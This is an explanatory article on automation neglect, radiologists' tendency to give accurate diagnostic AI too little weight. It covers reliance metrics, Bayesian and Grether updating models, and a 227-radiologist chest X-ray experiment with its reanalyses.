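# Automation neglect: when medical experts underweight accurate AI in diagnosis

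## What it means to discount an accurate AI

Automation neglect is the tendency to give an AI's prediction less weight, relative to one's own information, than its accuracy warrants. Economists first used the term to describe radiologists, but the problem can affect any clinician who consults an AI program before deciding on a diagnosis. The opposite error, giving the prediction too much weight, is called automation bias.

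Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital short of breath. The physician suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs, and orders a CT scan. A radiologist checks the hundreds of cross-sectional images and sees no clot. An AI program that is usually more accurate than this radiologist flags one. The radiologist looks again, finds nothing convincing, and reports the scan as clear.

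Disagreements like this one are routine in some hospitals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 such scans at a large academic health system. When the program flags a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious region. In the first year of use, radiologists rejected 30% of the flags.

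### When the expert and the AI disagree

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a disagreement means that exactly one of the two is right. The radiologist can keep the first reading or change it, so there are four possible outcomes, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use to measure how well people handle advice. For the lung scan they look like this:

| | Radiologist keeps "clear" | Radiologist changes to "clot" |
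|---|---|---|
| There is a clot (the AI was right) | Underreliance | Correct reliance on the AI |
| There is no clot (the first reading was right) | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |

Underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice when one's own judgment is wrong. Overreliance is accepting incorrect AI advice when one's own judgment was, or would have been, right. Neither is the same as missing a disease. If a radiologist sees a clot and the AI does not, rejecting correct AI advice would put a healthy patient on blood thinners, while accepting incorrect advice would send a sick patient home.

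The count excludes cases where the expert and the AI agree from the start. If both read a scan as clear and the expert reports it as clear, nobody can tell whether the AI had any influence. For the same reason, Schemmer and colleagues want a record of the person's judgment before the advice arrives. In many experiments, participants see the AI's output together with the case, so researchers have to infer what the expert would have decided alone.

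Some definitions ignore what the person thought before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as overreliance. By that definition, a physician who would have missed a tumor anyway overrelies on an AI that also misses it. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters ethically, because a program that leads a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis does something worse than fail to help. They also treat reliance as behavior, so a survey about trust does not measure it. A radiologist can distrust a program and still follow its advice.

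### A single wrong rejection and a bad policy

If the patient did have a clot, the rejection was a case of underreliance, but the radiologist's way of using the AI may still be sound. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading reliance by how each case turns out. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to that AI has chosen well, even when the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would instead grade the strategy by whether the person sided with whichever of the two was more likely to be right, given what anyone could know at the time.

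Judging radiologists by how often they over-rely on AI can rank them differently from judging them by accuracy. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 scans, with the AI right on 70 and the radiologist right on 30. If nothing helps the radiologist tell the two groups apart, the best policy is to side with the AI every time, which produces 70 correct diagnoses and 30 cases of overreliance. A radiologist who sides with the AI on only 40 scans, picked no better than at random, can expect 46 correct diagnoses, 42 cases of underreliance and 12 of overreliance. Someone who counted only overreliance would therefore tell the more accurate radiologist to be more skeptical of the AI.

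In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that published research can make the same teams appear to rely on AI both too little and too much. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance. But when researchers sort the same teams' errors case by case, most of the loss can come from accepting bad advice. Guo and colleagues therefore define underreliance over many cases, as siding with the AI in a smaller share of disagreements than a rational decision-maker would. They separately measure the loss from siding with it in the wrong cases, which a radiologist could incur even while following the AI exactly as often as is ideal.

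Automation neglect is likewise a matter of policy, and it concerns how much weight experts give the AI more than whether they accept or reject its output. For example, a radiologist might raise the estimated chance of a clot from 10% to 20% after seeing the flag, when correctly combining the scan and the flag would give 50%. The radiologist has used the flag but given it too little weight. The formal definition compares the expert's revised probability with the one that correct updating would produce, and estimating the difference takes many cases. A rejection rate doesn't measure this difference. At the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, rejections of flagged clots fell from 30% to 12% by the second year, and the researchers say the drop could reflect either learning or growing automation bias.

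Experts also have good reasons to reject advice, especially when they have information the program never received. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an opacity, a pale patch on a chest X-ray that could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but if the patient has had no persistent cough, blood and therefore cancer become more plausible. A program that receives only the image lacks this information, so a radiologist who has read the patient's history may be right to overrule it, even if the program is better at reading X-rays.

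Knowing where a program tends to fail can also justify rejecting its output. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gives Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that errs on 30% of scans when the patient has moved. In the same article, Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines an AI that detects 95% of lung nodules where radiologists detect 90%. He expects the radiologist to catch some of the 5% that the AI misses, because people and programs err on different images. If the AI's errors had no pattern and the expert had no information to add, the expert would gain nothing by overruling the more accurate AI.

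### Programs that return probabilities and programs that return text

The evidence concerns two different kinds of AI. Image classifiers take a picture and return a probability for each finding on a fixed list. Agarwal and colleagues used one called CheXpert, whose developers trained it in 2019 on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, labeled for fourteen findings. Other products give the radiologist less information. The lung-clot program returns only "detected" or "not detected", so a borderline case looks the same as an obvious one. Kottler wants such tools to report how certain each result is.

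Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take text and answer in text. A physician can describe a patient's symptoms, history and test results and get a list of possible diagnoses with arguments for each. Researchers often test this use with vignettes, which are written patient cases that physicians work through outside the clinic. The cough is less of a problem here because the physician can type it in, but the model still lacks anything the physician leaves out.

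When an AI gives a probability, researchers can calculate how far an expert's opinion should have moved. They usually can't do this when it gives a few paragraphs of argument, so studies of language models mostly compare how good the final diagnoses are. Text may also persuade in ways a number does not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the answer merits, but the reviewers found no study that tested this directly.

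### How studies keep score

Most of the research compares three conditions: experts diagnosing cases without AI (unaided), experts diagnosing with the AI's output in view (assisted), and the AI's output taken as the diagnosis (AI-alone). If experts combined the AI's output with their own judgment correctly, assisted experts should on average do at least as well as the better of the expert and the AI alone. When they do worse than the AI alone, they have combined the information incorrectly, but automation neglect is not the only possible cause. Experts can also follow the AI on the wrong cases, or commit what Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence although it rests partly on what the expert has already seen in the same image.

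In these comparisons, "right" means matching the diagnostic standard, the answer a study counts as correct. For a suspected tumor, a biopsy can supply that answer. Most conditions visible on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, and when one exists, physicians order it mainly for patients whose images already worried a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues instead averaged the judgments of five experienced chest radiologists. In their study, an accurate AI is one that agrees with that panel, so a participant who disagreed with both the AI and the panel might occasionally have been right about the patient.

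The AUC, one of two recurring measures of accuracy, scores how well a reader or an AI ranks diseased cases above healthy ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is.

Positive predictive value, the share of patients called back or flagged who turn out to have the disease, depends heavily on how common the disease is. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which programs for detecting lung clots caught 88% of the scans with a clot and correctly cleared 86% of those without. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, the program flags 88 of them and 126 healthy patients, so its positive predictive value is 41%. If only 10 of the 1,000 have a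 clot, it flags about 9 of them and 139 healthy patients, and the value falls to 6%, even though the program's accuracy rates are the same. A radiologist who rejected nine flags in ten in the second group would look stubborn but could be right every time.

### From too much trust to too little

Engineers and psychologists worried about how people use automation long before hospitals bought AI, and much of their concern was that people trusted it too much. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, opens with a 1995 airline crash near Cali, Colombia. The crew had typed part of a navigation beacon's code and accepted the first match on the computer's list. That beacon was near Bogotá, behind them, and the aircraft turned toward it and hit a mountain. In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined "automation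 bias" for the habit of letting automated cues replace one's own search for information. The term later spread from aviation to medicine.

Researchers called overreliance on automation "misuse" and underuse of it "disuse", and Dzindolet and colleagues reported both from very similar experiments. Students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When a detection program gave its answer first, students erred on 27% of the pictures the program got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted as misuse. In other experiments, the program gave its answer only after the student had answered, and students then chose whose answers would determine a small reward. Even among students who had learned that the program was far more accurate, 81% chose their own.

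The second result is more convincing evidence of misuse, because betting on oneself against a program known to be far better is hard to defend. The gap between 27% and 13% does not by itself establish misuse, since even someone who gives a program exactly the right weight will err more often when it is wrong.

Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 studies found that statistical formulas predicted better than human judges, and a meta-analysis of 136 studies in 2000 put the average advantage at 10%, yet people kept choosing the human. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reluctance and tested one cause. In the first of their five studies, 361 people were about to predict how well real business students had done, and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had already seen the model's forecasts and results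 were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

It is uncertain how far this aversion carries over to hospitals. The participants came from a university laboratory and an online labor market, not from medicine, and they faced an all-or-nothing choice, whereas a radiologist can give the AI partial weight. The aversion is also not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment.

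In the first version of their radiology paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) described automation bias as one way of misweighting information and defined automation neglect as the opposite error. They found neglect in practicing radiologists, whose diagnoses did not improve on average when they saw AI predictions more accurate than most of their own. If other clinicians behave the same way, warning them not to trust AI could make their diagnoses worse. In which kinds of diagnosis, if any, is too little trust a larger error than too much?

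## How underweighting is defined and measured

To judge whether an expert trusted an AI too little or too much, researchers need to know how much its output should have changed the expert's estimate. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%. The odds are the chance that the disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent, which is 30/70, or 0.43. An AI then flags the image for pneumonia. How much this should raise the odds depends on the flag's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the AI flags patients with pneumonia as patients without it. If it flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 8% of those without, the ratio is 10. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, giving 4.3, which corresponds to a probability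 of 81%.

This calculation is valid only if the flag is independent evidence. Among patients with pneumonia, the AI must be no more likely to flag images that worried the radiologist than images that did not. The same must be true among patients without pneumonia.

Researchers usually work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio then becomes addition. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 30% has log-odds of −0.85. A likelihood ratio of 10 adds 2.30, which raises the log-odds from −0.85 to about 1.5, or a probability of 81%. A given piece of evidence always adds the same amount to the log-odds, but it changes the probability much more in the middle of the range than near the ends. The same ratio of 10 raises a probability of 1% to only 9%.

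### The two weights

Agarwal and colleagues describe imperfect updating with a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 to study how people depart from Bayes' rule:

> log-odds the expert reports after seeing the AI's output = b × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI's signal) + d × (log-odds from the expert's own information)

The AI's signal is the output the expert sees. The expert gives this signal weight b and their own information weight d. An expert who updates correctly gives both a weight of 1 and uses a likelihood ratio for the AI's signal that accounts for what they already know. An expert shows automation neglect if b is less than d, and automation bias if b is greater.

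In the main estimate from their chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. With these weights, the radiologist who started at 30% ends up with log odds of (0.26 × 2.30) + (0.88 × −0.85) = −0.15, or a probability of 46%. The flag raised their estimate by 16 percentage points when it should have raised it by 51, and they still think the patient probably doesn't have pneumonia.

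The definition compares the two weights with each other, not with 1. A radiologist with b and d both at 0.5 would end at 67%, which is also too low, but this isn't automation neglect because the radiologist discounts their own reading just as much as the AI's. Economists call this under-inference, and advice to trust the AI more would address only part of it.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on another patient's X-ray, recognizes from the patient's history that it is probably an old scar, and puts the chance of disease at 10%. The AI puts it at 40%. In this group of patients 20% have the disease, so the AI's number looks like evidence of disease. Its odds are 0.67 and the base rate's are 0.25, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7.

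But the AI's 40% is based entirely on the shadow that the radiologist has already seen and explained. Among patients with such a shadow, the AI gives 40% whether or not the disease is present. Given what the radiologist knows, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1, its logarithm is 0, and the radiologist's estimate should stay at 10%.

A radiologist who treats the 40% as independent evidence, an error called signal dependence neglect, but otherwise updates perfectly goes to 23%. With b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, the same error leads to 16%, so an expert can underweight the AI and still move too far. About half of the six-point overshoot comes from d, because a weight below 1 on one's own information pulls a confident answer toward 50% even when the AI adds nothing.

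For this patient, the low b limited the error. Training the radiologist to give the AI full weight, without teaching them to recognize shared evidence, could have made the answer worse.

Signal dependence neglect can move an expert's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a conspicuous shadow and puts the probability of disease at 60%. When such a shadow is disease, the AI usually gives 80% or more, but this time it gives 40%, which is a reason to lower the estimate. A radiologist who compares the 40% with the base rate of 20% will see a reason to raise it instead, and with the weights 0.26 and 0.88 will go up to 65%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of the unaided assessments they analyzed, the comparison with the base rate pointed in the opposite direction from the correct update.

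### When advice can make a decision worse

Whether a misjudged probability does harm depends on the decision that follows. If missing a disease is twice as bad as ordering an unnecessary follow-up, the best policy is to order a follow-up whenever the probability of disease is above 33%.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that an expert whose only mistake is automation neglect, with b below 1 and d equal to 1, can never expect to decide worse with the AI than without it. For example, the radiologist at 30% would not order a follow-up unaided. If a flag changes this decision, even the underweighted evidence raised the probability above 33%, and at full weight it would have raised it further. So whenever neglectful experts change a decision, a perfect updater would have made the same change. The harm from neglect comes from the changes that the expert should have made but didn't.

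Automation bias, by contrast, can lead to a decision that neither an unaided radiologist nor a perfect updater would make. Suppose the radiologist says 20% and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Correct updating gives 27%, which is below the threshold for ordering a follow-up. With b at 2 and d at 1, the radiologist reaches 36% and orders one.

A value of d other than 1 can also do harm, even when b is smaller than d. With d at 0.88, a radiologist who starts with a probability of 32% and sees an uninformative AI output moves to 34% and crosses the threshold. The shift is small, so it changes few decisions. Agarwal and colleagues set d to 1 in most of their theoretical discussion because their estimate is close to 1.

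Signal dependence neglect is more dangerous, because it can cause harm at any positive values of b and d. Suppose the radiologist again starts at 30%, and the AI gives 40% against a base rate of 20% because of a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. Even with b at only 0.26 and d at 1, the radiologist's estimate rises to 36% and the patient gets a needless follow-up. If AI assistance reliably makes experts' decisions worse in some group of cases, automation neglect with d equal to 1 can't be the whole explanation.

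### Estimating the weights

In classic laboratory tests of Bayes' rule, participants watch someone draw colored balls from an urn. The experimenter chose its contents, so they can calculate the likelihood ratio exactly. Researchers can't do this in radiology because nobody can write down everything a radiologist noticed in an image.

Agarwal and colleagues get around this by having the same radiologist estimate a probability for the same patient with and without the AI. The assisted probability is the left side of the formula, and the unaided one stands in for the radiologist's own information.

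The researchers use Bayes' rule to calculate the remaining term, the likelihood ratio, on a log scale. They take the correct log-odds given both the AI's prediction and the radiologist's information, and subtract the log-odds given the radiologist's information alone. To estimate the log-odds given both, they trained a statistical model to predict the expert panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities, the AI's predictions and the radiologist's identity. In effect, the model estimates how often the panel found disease when, for example, a radiologist said 10% and the AI gave 40%. If the estimate is 10%, the AI's prediction added no information. The prediction for each patient came from a version of the model trained only on other patients, so the model could not simply memorize the panel's verdicts.

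To test for signal dependence neglect, they also calculated the likelihood ratio naively, comparing the AI's number only with the base rate. This version explained the assisted answers better than two versions that allow for overlap between the radiologist's information and the AI's, and it gave weights of 0.26 and 0.88. In the other two versions, d was about 1 and b was 0.25 or 0.53. Automation neglect appears in all three, but its size depends on which other errors one thinks radiologists make.

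The method's most demanding assumption is that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture all of the overlap between the radiologist's information and the AI's. Two radiologists might both say 30%, one because of a faint shadow and the other because of the patient's fever. If the AI's prediction also rests on the shadow, it adds less to what the first radiologist knows, but their identical answers don't show this difference. In one version of the method, Agarwal and colleagues reduce this problem by using each radiologist's answers about every condition on the X-ray, which reveal more about what the radiologist saw than a single number does.

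Radiologists may also notice different things when they look at the same image twice. A radiologist's unaided answer is then a noisy measure of what they knew when they saw the AI's prediction, and the noise can distort both weights. The researchers correct for this by using other radiologists' answers about the same patient, which are based on the same image but should not share that radiologist's random errors.

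Some technical choices matter little. When Agarwal and colleagues used a different kind of statistical model in a November 2025 version of the paper, they got 0.26 and 0.87. Adding squared terms to the formula barely changed the estimated point at which radiologists would order a follow-up. These checks are important because the researchers registered the experiment in advance but not this estimation procedure.

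Disease is not necessarily present in 30% of the cases that people rate at 30%, and correcting for this makes a large difference. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the unaided probabilities to match how often the panel found disease, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. The naive version still fit best, and b was still slightly below d. With these weights, the first patient's probability would end at 70% instead of 46%, and the second patient's at 31% instead of 16%.

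There is a good case for the adjustment because the formula requires the correct probability given what the radiologist saw, which may differ from the probability the radiologist stated. After the adjustment, radiologists underweight the AI and their own reading almost equally, which is closer to under-inference than to neglect. The evidence that they count shared information twice is therefore stronger than the evidence that they strongly favor their own reading over the AI's.

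### Rules that fit better

The formula may also misdescribe how people use advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested it against two alternatives in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the unknown process behind an AI's advice). Each of 377 US adults viewed 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21. An AI then gave one of two messages, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate.

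This produced 60,252 usable pairs of answers. The AI was right about 76% of the faces. Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% for 62% of the faces, and their final answers for 66%. They kept their first answer 78.6% of the time.

A version of the Grether formula fitted to these answers gives a weight of 0.51 to the AI's advice and 0.78 to people's own information, so by the usual definition they also show automation neglect. But the formula captures only 42% of the predictable variation in how they revised their answers, while both alternatives capture more than 90%.

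The alternatives do not use likelihood ratios. Under the contraction rule, people move a fixed share of the way toward a fixed target. After the advice "Over 21", they move an estimated 30% of the way to a probability of 85%, and after "Under 21", an estimated 23% of the way to 14%. Under weighted inertial updating, people whose first answer agrees with the advice keep that answer, and everyone else moves 56% of the way to 50%.

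The table shows the result of applying each rule to three typical starting points, using the parameters that Kovach and colleagues estimated. The column for correct updating assumes that the advice is independent evidence.

| First answer and advice | Correct updating | Grether formula | Contraction rule | Inertial rule | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, "Over 21" | 7% | 10% | 27% | 29% | 32% |
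| About 45%, "Over 21" | 69% | 62% | 57% | 48% | About 53% |
| 97.6%, "Under 21" | 91% | 91% | 78% | 71% | 78% |

Participants who were unsure changed their estimates much less than they should have, while those who were nearly certain and whom the AI contradicted changed theirs much more. The Grether formula can't reproduce this pattern because adding the same evidence to the log-odds shifts a probability least when it is near 0% or 100%. Participants spent a median of four seconds on their first answer, so some of those who said 2% may not have meant it and may have taken the AI's disagreement as a reason to look again.

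This makes it harder to read b as the strength of a single habit. A b below d still indicates that, on average, the advice counted for less than the person's own judgment. But it doesn't show that people discount every piece of AI evidence by the same factor, and in this experiment the same weights would badly mispredict what someone does after a confident first answer. The alternatives don't describe everyone either. Kovach and colleagues found that the Grether formula described about a third of participants better than a more flexible version of the inertial rule did.

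It is uncertain how far this applies to radiologists. The participants were laypeople who glanced at faces and received a two-way verdict, whereas the radiologists saw a probability. Kovach and colleagues re-examined the radiologists' data and found what they call suggestive evidence of a similar pattern. When the AI's prediction was fairly confident, radiologists revised their answers more if it contradicted a confident first answer, and less if their first answer was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues treated probabilities below 5% as 5% and those above 95% as 95% to keep the log-odds finite, which makes their estimates less informative about the most confident answers.

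Even where the formula fits, a low b can reflect either poor updating or a mistaken belief about how the AI performs. Suppose the first radiologist believes that a flag doubles the odds of pneumonia, when it actually multiplies them by ten. Applying Bayes' rule correctly to that belief raises the estimate from 30% to 46%, the same result that the weights 0.26 and 0.88 produced. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on which explanation applies to radiologists. Kovach and colleagues point out that if a person may believe anything about the AI, Bayes' rule can justify any revision that starts and ends strictly between 0% and 100%.

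If mistaken beliefs were the cause, telling people how accurate the AI is should help. Kovach and colleagues told about half of their participants its overall accuracy and, with every piece of advice, its success rates for people over and under 21. These participants revised their answers in almost the same way as the others. But when asked afterward how often the AI had been right, they also gave similar estimates, averaging 68% compared with 67% in the uninformed group. Participants who rated the AI as more accurate did give its advice more weight, so information that people absorbed might still have raised b.

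## The chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists

The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 come from an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. They wanted to know whether the predictions made diagnoses more accurate and, if not, what mistakes radiologists made in using them.

### Two kinds of information, three designs

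The experiment had four conditions: participants saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained what the hospital knew when a physician ordered the X-ray, such as vital signs, laboratory results and the physician's note. The note could describe the symptoms in detail or consist of the single word "Trauma". The AI saw only the X-ray, so if the history made radiologists more accurate, they would have useful information that the AI lacked.

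The 324 patients came from Stanford's health system. The AI was CheXpert, which had not been trained on any of these patients' images. It gave its probabilities without an explanation or heat map.

Most participants worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals. Another 33 were staff radiologists at Vinmec, a hospital system in Vietnam. Only about 14% of participants worked in the United States, but every participant routinely diagnosed US patients. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before.

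Before starting, participants learned how CheXpert worked and how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research. They looked at its predictions for 50 example X-rays and had to answer comprehension questions correctly, including one about whether the AI used the clinical history. In a survey afterward, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice, so outright distrust of the tool is unlikely to explain the results.

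For each patient, participants used a slider to report the probability of each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings that the researchers had chosen in advance: airspace opacity, where part of the lung looks white because something other than air fills it, and cardiomediastinal abnormality, where the heart or the space between the lungs looks abnormal.

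It is hard to compare the same radiologist's answers about the same patient with and without AI, because someone who remembers the AI's prediction is no longer unaided. The researchers used three designs, each with a different weakness:

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Fifteen patients in each condition, and no patient twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
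| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without AI, then with it |

The first design rules out memory effects but doesn't show how one radiologist's opinion of one patient changes. The second design shows this, provided that two weeks is long enough to forget. It seems to have been, because in the second session radiologists' answers moved toward an AI prediction that was on the screen but not toward one they had seen only in the first session. In the third design, radiologists always see the AI prediction last, so they have nothing to forget, but a second look at an X-ray could change their minds even without AI. The effect of AI on accuracy did not differ detectably between the designs.

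The diagnostic standard was the average judgment of five Mount Sinai specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, who read all 324 X-rays along with the clinical histories. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. By this standard, about 15% of the cases were positive for the two main findings. Some participants in the first and third designs could also win a $120 gift card, and their odds were better the closer their answers were to the panel's. The offer did not make them more accurate.

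### Gains that cancelled out

CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85 when measured against the panel, higher than that of 78% of the participants. It outperformed 89% of radiologists at spotting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but only 43% at spotting pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung.

Agarwal and colleagues also used a statistical formula to combine each radiologist's unaided answer with the AI's prediction. The combination reached an AUC of 0.88, modestly higher than the AI alone, so the radiologists' answers did add some information.

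Seeing the AI's predictions moved participants' probability estimates closer to the AI's. The average difference fell by 18.3%, from about 21 percentage points to about 17. Since the AI was more accurate than most participants, one would expect this shift to improve their accuracy.

Giving radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimated probability of disease and the panel's verdict, so an estimate of 30% is off by 30 points if the panel found no disease and by 70 if it did. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 22.6 points. Adding the clinical history cut it by 0.9 points, or 4.0%, while adding the AI's predictions raised it by 0.3 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they had AI.

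Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, counted the answers differently and found a slightly better result for AI. The reanalysis covered all 15 findings with an AI prediction and treated any probability above 50% as a "yes". Radiologists were correct 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it, or about one more correct answer in 200.

The average effect of roughly zero combines gains and losses in accuracy. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt the accuracy of those who had been confident that the patient did not have the disease.

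Suppose a radiologist assesses two patients, neither of whom has an airspace opacity. For the first, the radiologist estimates a 15% probability of an opacity, sees the AI's estimate of 5%, and moves to 10%, which reduces the error by 5 points. For the second, the radiologist starts at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 45%, and moves to 25%, which increases the error by 5 points. The radiologist moved toward the AI's estimate both times, but the average error did not change.

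For AI predictions between 20% and 60%, radiologists reported higher probabilities with the AI than without it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that someone who updated correctly would have reported lower ones on average. Signal dependence neglect can produce this pattern, since even a prediction of 40% is high compared with a base rate of 15%.

### Three models of the mistake

To identify the mistake, the researchers compared how well the three versions of the Grether formula explained 11,420 pairs of answers from the second and third designs. The versions differ in how fully radiologists account for overlap between the AI's evidence and their own: not at all, only for the finding in question, or for everything they and the AI reported about the X-ray. A person who updated perfectly would fit the last version with both weights equal to 1.

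| What radiologists take into account | Weight on the AI (b) | Weight on own information (d) | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Overlap on the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The last column is the J-statistic, which measures how strongly a model's errors still depend on information that should be unrelated to them, so lower is better. The first version, which combines automation neglect with signal dependence neglect, fits far better than the other two. If the models fit equally well, the chance of seeing such a gap would be below one in a thousand.

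For a more concrete test, Agarwal and colleagues asked where AI should help and where it should hurt. They sorted the unaided assessments by whether a radiologist who ignored the overlap but otherwise updated perfectly would move in the right direction without going too far, move in the right direction but overshoot, or move in the wrong direction. The table shows how much AI changed the average error in each group, in percentage points, alongside the change that each kind of updating would have produced. Negative numbers are improvements.

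| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Observed | Correct updating | Neglect of the AI only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.3 |

Weighted by their shares, the observed changes add up to an increase of only 0.2 points, because smaller losses in the other assessments nearly cancel the large gain in a quarter of them. A model with only automation neglect predicts an improvement in every row, while the model with both errors correctly predicts the direction of all three changes.

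The model with both errors is good at predicting when AI hurts radiologists but poor at predicting how much it helps them. In the first row, it predicts an improvement of only 1.8 points, while radiologists improved by 9.5. The model with neglect alone comes closer in that row.

Correct updating would have reduced the average error by 7.7 points, about a third. Some of that reduction would come from correcting exaggerated probabilities, which would reduce error even without AI. Participants reported an average probability of 23% for findings that were present in 15% of cases, and the calculation for correct updating also removes this exaggeration.

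### Who gained

AI made 48% of the radiologists more accurate on the two main findings, and the weights b and d also varied from person to person. If hospitals could tell in advance who would benefit, they could give AI only to those radiologists.

Yu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the experiment to look for characteristics that predict which radiologists benefit from AI. They used data from 140 of the radiologists and all 15 findings with an AI prediction. AI's effect on each radiologist's average error varied from an increase of 1.3 percentage points to a reduction of 1.4, which is a wide range given that unaided errors averaged between about 6 and 14 points. Years of experience, specializing in chest radiology, and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit, either individually or combined in one model.

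Unaided skill did not reliably predict the gain from AI either, which is surprising because weaker radiologists have more room to improve. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the gain on another, to keep luck from distorting the result. Some radiologists look weak only because they had bad luck with the X-rays they read unaided. On average, their luck returns to normal when they read with AI, so they seem to improve even if the AI did nothing. Without the separate sets of patients, the researchers found a strong but false relationship, in which each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points of additional benefit.

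Martin reached a somewhat different conclusion with data from all 227 radiologists. Accuracy alone was again a weak predictor of how much a radiologist gained from AI. But less accurate radiologists gained more than others whose confidence was equally realistic, and radiologists with more realistic confidence gained more than others who were equally accurate.

The AI's effect on radiologists' error depended more on the accuracy of the individual prediction than on any radiologist trait Yu and colleagues examined. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's average, seeing it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by 16.8 points. AI errors that large were very rare, but they show that people who underweight an AI on average can still move their estimates considerably toward it when it is badly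 wrong.

### Dividing the work

If radiologists misuse the AI's predictions, a hospital might do better not to show them every prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the cases among the AI alone, an unaided radiologist and an assisted one. The AI reads every X-ray first, at no cost, and its prediction determines who makes the decision. For each value of the prediction, the policy chooses the option with the lowest total cost:

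> total cost = (cost of a missed diagnosis × expected decision loss) + cost of the radiologist's time

The decision loss is 1 for a missed diagnosis and a fraction of 1 for a false alarm. The researchers inferred the fraction from the probabilities at which participants recommended follow-up, and the median participant treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed diagnosis. A radiologist's time costs $10 per patient with or without AI, because AI did not make radiologists faster.

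Nobody knows the right dollar value for a missed diagnosis, so the researchers tried a wide range. If a missed diagnosis is valued at $1,000, involving a radiologist is worth the $10 only if it prevents at least one missed diagnosis, or two false alarms, per 100 patients. At $100, it would have to prevent ten times as many. Below $100, the best policy for airspace opacity is to leave almost every case to the AI.

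As the cost of a missed diagnosis rises, radiologists take over more cases, but even when that cost is so high that their time hardly matters, they decide only 51% of cases. In most of these, they should work without AI. Compared with having a radiologist read every case without AI, the policy that minimizes decision loss makes better decisions and saves $4.90 per patient.

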